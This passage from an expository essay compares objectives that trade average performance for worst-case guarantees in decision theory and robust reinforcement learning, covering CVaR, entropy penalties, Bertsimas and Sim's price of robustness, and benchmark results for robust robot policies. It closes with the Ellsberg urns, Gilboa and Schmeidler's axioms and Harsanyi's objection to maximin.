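The calculation above maximised the average subject to a threshold, which is the most direct compromise. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) train simulated robots this way, maximising the return in the ordinary environment while requiring a minimum return under the worst disturbance. Their method multiplies any shortfall from this minimum by a multiplier and subtracts the result from the objective. The multiplier rises when the policy misses the minimum and falls when the policy meets it.

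Keeping the multiplier fixed amounts to maximising a weighted sum,

(1 − w) · average + w · minimum

In the example, each unit of guarantee above 2 lowers the average value by 1.5. The weighted sum is therefore maximized by S if w is below 0.6 and by the max-min mixture if w is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6, all the mixtures in between have the same weighted sum. No weight makes the policy that guarantees 3 the only maximizer, so a designer who wants that level has to state it as a constraint.

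The same score can be read as a minimum over priors. A weight of w on the minimum lets an adversary move a share w of the prior wherever it hurts the agent most. If the prior starts with equal weights, the adversary can lower the probability of A to (1 − w)/2. At w = 0.6 this is 0.2, the probability of A under the least favourable prior, and the agent begins to hedge at exactly this weight.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction α of cases. With two equally likely environments, it equals the minimum if α is at most one half. With α = 0.8, it counts all of the worse environment and three fifths of the better one, so S scores (0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10)/0.8 = 5, and the max-min mixture scores 3.6. With α = 0.55, S scores 2.7. The choice switches from the mixture to S as α rises past 0.625, where the worse environment has a weight of 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, the same as in the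 least favourable prior.

CVaR does not guarantee a minimum return in each environment once it averages over several environments. If a policy earns −50 in one of 100 equally likely environments and 10 in the rest, the mean of its worst tenth is 4. Its CVaR at that level is therefore higher than that of a policy that earns 3 everywhere.

A "case" can also be a single outcome instead of an environment's expected value, and this changes which policy is chosen. T earns 2 in A and S earns 2 in B, so every mixture of the two yields 2 exactly half the time, and the worst half of its outcomes averages 2. U always yields 3, so outcome-based CVaR with α = 0.5 selects U, although a mixture of S and T has higher expected values in both environments.

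Soft-robust objectives keep the set of possible environments but replace the minimum over it with an expectation. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) takes this approach and treats worst-case analysis as too pessimistic because it assumes a hostile environment. With equal weights, the expectation is the average, which selects S. A soft-robust objective makes the agent consider many environments but guarantees no level of performance in any of them.

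Another compromise charges the adversary for moving away from a trusted model. QuantEcon's *Robustness*, a set of lecture notes on economic modelling, uses a price θ per unit of relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the trusted model gives A and B equal weight, a policy's score works out as

−θ ln(½e^(−V(π, A)/θ) + ½e^(−V(π, B)/θ))

The score is close to the average when θ is large, because the adversary can do little, and close to the minimum when θ is small. In the example, the best probability of S is 0.2 + 0.139θ, up to a limit of 1. Unlike the weighted sum, this rule moves smoothly between the extremes, and θ = 2.16 gives the mixture that guarantees 3.

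The penalty also gives a loose floor on the policy's performance. If the adversary puts all the weight on a single environment, the penalty is θ ln 2, so the policy must earn at least its score minus θ ln 2 in each environment. At θ = 2.16 the score is 4.02 and the floor is 2.52, while the true minimum is 3.

| Objective | Probability of S | Average | Minimum | Can the designer set the minimum? |
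|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, or soft-robust | 1 | 6 | 2 | no |
| Average, with a guarantee of 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 | yes |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 2 | no |
| CVaR of environments, α = 0.55 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | no |
| Entropy penalty, θ = 2.16 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 | only indirectly, through θ |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | no, it takes the highest available |

Minimax regret, with p = 0.8, lies on the same frontier, at an average of 5.4 and a minimum of 2.4.

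### The price of robustness

Designers can also give up less average performance by requiring the guarantee over a smaller class. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim let the designer choose the size of that class in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), whose title became the usual name for the trade-off. They studied linear programs whose coefficients may each differ from their estimates by up to a known amount. Their method protects against any Γ of the coefficients taking their worst values at once. Setting Γ to 0 gives the ordinary solution, and setting it to the number of uncertain coefficients gives the full worst case.

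For example, suppose a lorry must carry 100 crates that weigh about 10 kg each, with an error of up to 1 kg either way. Full protection requires a capacity of 1,100 kg, while protection against the largest possible error in any 30 crates requires 1,030 kg. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that the load exceeds 1,030 kg is at most e^(−Γ²/2n) = e^(−4.5), or 1.1%. The first 30 kg of spare capacity therefore provides most of the protection, and eliminating the remaining risk takes another 70 kg.

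Guarding against only the small class sacrifices little average performance because large independent errors are rarely all in the same direction. If one faulty scale weighed every crate, the errors would be correlated, and 1,030 kg could easily be too little. The guarantee against any 30 errors would still hold, but the 1.1% figure would no longer apply.

*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) also varies the size of the class, for systems that evolve linearly under random noise and have costs that grow with the square of the deviations. The class contains the noise distributions within a given distance of an estimate. The study increases this distance from 0 to 10 in ten randomly generated two-period problems and measures two gaps. The nominal gap is the extra cost of the robust policy when the estimate is right, and the worst-case gap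 is the extra cost of the ordinary policy when the noise is as bad as the class allows. The robust policy had much lower worst-case costs, especially at large distances. The experiment compares exactly optimal policies, so weak training cannot explain the difference.

The class can also contain reward functions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies to perform well under the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy reward. Tests with correlations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 suggested that intermediate values may give a better balance between caution and optimism.

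### Measured costs in reinforcement learning

Researchers seldom measure average return over the whole class. They usually report the return in one undisturbed environment, which is equivalent to averaging under a prior that puts all its weight on that environment.

Andam and colleagues tested three simulated robots whose sensor readings an attacker could alter slightly at every step. They trained eight kinds of policy for 2 million steps each and attacked each policy with 2,328 learned attackers. For each robot, the table shows the policies with the highest undisturbed return and the highest return under attack, plus one in between for HalfCheetah. Methods whose names begin with RaC adjust the multiplier during training.

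| Robot | Method | Undisturbed return | Lowest return under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 |
| Walker2d | RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,644 |
| Hopper | SA-Reg | 3,555 | 1,129 |
| Hopper | RaC-Radial | 2,617 | 1,487 |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-Mono | 5,335 | 4,670 |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 |

Giving up 13% of the undisturbed return on Walker2d multiplied the return under attack by 25, while giving up 26% on Hopper raised it by only 32%. The HalfCheetah figures fit the concave shape that theory predicts. Moving from the first policy to the second loses 0.6 points of undisturbed return for each point gained under attack, and moving from the second to the third loses 2.7. This evidence is only suggestive, because the methods differ in more than how conservative they are and some of the results vary widely between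 runs.

The returns under attack were measured only against the attackers that were tried, so they are not guarantees, and Andam and colleagues reported the policies that had withstood those attackers best. Training also enforces the constraint only approximately. RaC-Radial's Hopper policy lost 43% under attack, although its tolerance was 20%. Tightening the tolerance did not reliably help. On HalfCheetah, under one family of attacks, RaC-Radial scored 4,680 with a tolerance of 20% and 888 with 10%.

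Poor training causes some of the loss in average performance that appears to come from robustness. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an adversary that changes the reward function. Many such changes do not alter the best behaviour, so the adversary can waste effort on them. Removing them from its options gave policies with higher returns than the ordinary max-min method, both in the worst case and in the undisturbed environment. The ordinary method had therefore not reached the frontier, and it lost more performance than a guarantee requires. M2TD3 had the same problem on Small HalfCheetah, where domain randomisation beat it on both measures.

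A broader comparison found no loss in average performance. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones under 220 kinds of disturbance, with five training runs per algorithm. On scores normalised for each task, the robust algorithms led by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and by 5.1 under the most severe. One might have expected them to trail under mild disturbances and lead only under severe ones.

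However, these scores are averages over disturbances, so they do not show what any policy guarantees. The robust group's lead is also partly due to stronger underlying learning algorithms. Protection against one class of disturbance did not reliably extend to others. When Chen and colleagues combined several kinds of disturbance, even the strongest robust algorithms scored less than half of what they scored without disturbances.

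### The case for paying

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment suggests that many people share Wald's caution about choosing without a prior. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) describe it with two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The first holds 50 of each colour, and the second holds them in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between red and black within each urn, but prefer either bet on the first urn to either bet on the second.

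No single prior fits these preferences, because preferring black from the known urn implies that black has a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and preferring red from the known urn implies the same about red. A set of priors in which the probability of black ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 does fit, because each bet on the unknown urn could then be worth as little as $40, while each bet on the known urn is worth $50.

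Ellsberg's experiment shows how people choose, not how they should choose. Their preference for the known urn is also hard to defend if they may pick the colour. They could toss a fair coin and bet on black after heads and red after tails. They would then win with probability one half whatever the unknown urn contains, which is as good as betting on the known urn. The experiment therefore gives a reason to hedge, but it gives a reason to accept worse odds to avoid the unknown urn only when hedging is impossible.

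Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the caution an axiomatic basis. Their subject is a person's preferences between acts, where an act yields a lottery over prizes in each state of the world. In the version published in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler use six axioms:

1. The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. Mixing two acts with the same constant act, one that yields the same lottery in every state, never changes which of them is better.
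3. Preferences are continuous, so a small enough chance of something much better or worse does not reverse a strict preference.
4. An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
5. If two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
6. The person is not indifferent between all acts.

The first five axioms hold exactly when the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. Adding the sixth makes that set unique.

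The second axiom is weaker than the usual one, which allows mixing with any act. A cautious agent needs the weaker version because the usual one would rule out the benefit of hedging. For example, S and T both have a minimum of 2. Mixing each equally with a constant 3 raises both minimums to 2.5, so they stay tied. Mixing each equally with S leaves S's minimum at 2 but raises T's to 3, because S does well where T does badly.

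The theorem shows that maximising a minimum can be consistent, but it does not determine how large the set of priors should be. A set with one prior satisfies every axiom, and the agent then maximises an average. In the example, suppose the probability of A may lie anywhere in an interval. If the whole interval is above 0.2, the agent plays S and gives up no average performance for a guarantee. If 0.2 lies strictly inside the interval, the agent plays the max-min mixture. So the axioms allow an agent to give up average performance for a guarantee, but they provide no reason to do so.

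The lack of a defensible prior is not a sufficient reason to hedge either. Disagreement about the prior supports hedging only when it is wide enough to change the best policy. If one person puts the probability of A at 0.3 and another puts it at 0.9, both should still play S.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known case against the worst-case rule in a review of the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls argued that people who did not know their place in society would choose its institutions by looking at the worst position in it. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the two disagreed about moral ideals rather than a technical point of decision theory. Harsanyi's objection to the rule doesn't depend on who was right about justice.

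*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) describes a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that he would have to fly to. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death. The maximin rule therefore selects the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is, and it would likewise forbid ever crossing a street.

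One reply is that a crash should count as a possible outcome within an environment, not as a separate environment. For example, the dull job might be worth 50, the excellent job in Chicago 100 and death −10,000. If the probability of a crash varies between environments but never exceeds one in a million, the Chicago job has an expected value of at least about 99.99 in all of them, so the worst-case rule selects it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis that limits the probability of a stroke works the same way.

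The reply answers Harsanyi's example but not his underlying point. If the class includes an environment where one flight in a hundred crashes, the Chicago job is worth −1 there and the rule selects New York. The traveller may find that environment extremely implausible, but the only way to reflect that under the rule is to leave the environment out of the class. The choice switches abruptly from Chicago to New York when the highest crash probability in the class passes 0.5%.

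Harsanyi also argues that nobody can avoid using subjective probabilities. A person who chooses to receive $100 if a candidate wins, rather than $100 if the candidate loses, acts as if the probability of a win is at least one half. On this view, someone who follows the worst-case rule acts as if the worst possibility were nearly certain.

The running example contradicts that last claim. An agent certain of B would play T, and one certain of A would play S. The max-min mixture is best only under a prior that gives A a probability of 0.2. If the agent cannot randomise, it plays U, which is not best under any prior. Likewise, no single assignment of probabilities fits all the choices people make with Ellsberg's urns, although each choice fits some assignment on its own.

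Harsanyi would answer that such choices break the postulates of rationality. He quotes two of these, that preferences should be transitive and that a better prize is preferable when the probability is the same. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule respects both. It breaks the strong version of independence, which is the postulate in dispute. His argument therefore shows that a worst-case agent departs from Bayesian theory, but not that the agent is inconsistent.

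### Is choosing the class a judgement of probability?

A critic can still say that the worst-case rule relies implicitly on probabilities, because choosing the class means treating excluded environments as impossible and letting any included one determine the outcome. Practice supports this criticism, since Bertsimas and Sim's bound lets a designer choose Γ for an acceptable chance of failure, and a set of models that contains the truth with 95% confidence is defined using a probability.

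QuantEcon uses the worst case to design rules, not to predict what will happen. It compares rules by the range of values each can produce as the models differ more from the trusted one. A robust rule has a narrower range, but it produces lower values when the trusted model is nearly right. The designer still has to decide how much the models may differ from the trusted one.

A better defence is that choosing a class requires less knowledge than choosing a prior, so people who cannot agree on a prior may still agree on a range of probabilities. To decide between S and the hedge, for example, one needs to know only whether the probability of A might be as low as 0.2.

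That advantage comes with greater sensitivity to which environments the class includes. In one environment discussed earlier, S earns −6 and the others earn 4. A Bayesian who gives this environment a probability of 1%, and splits the rest equally between A and B, finds that S averages 5.88 instead of 6 and still plays it. A designer who requires a guarantee of 2 must cut the probability of playing S from 1 to 0.2 as soon as the environment enters the class. A small mistake in a prior usually does little harm, but wrongly adding or omitting a single environment can change the policy completely.
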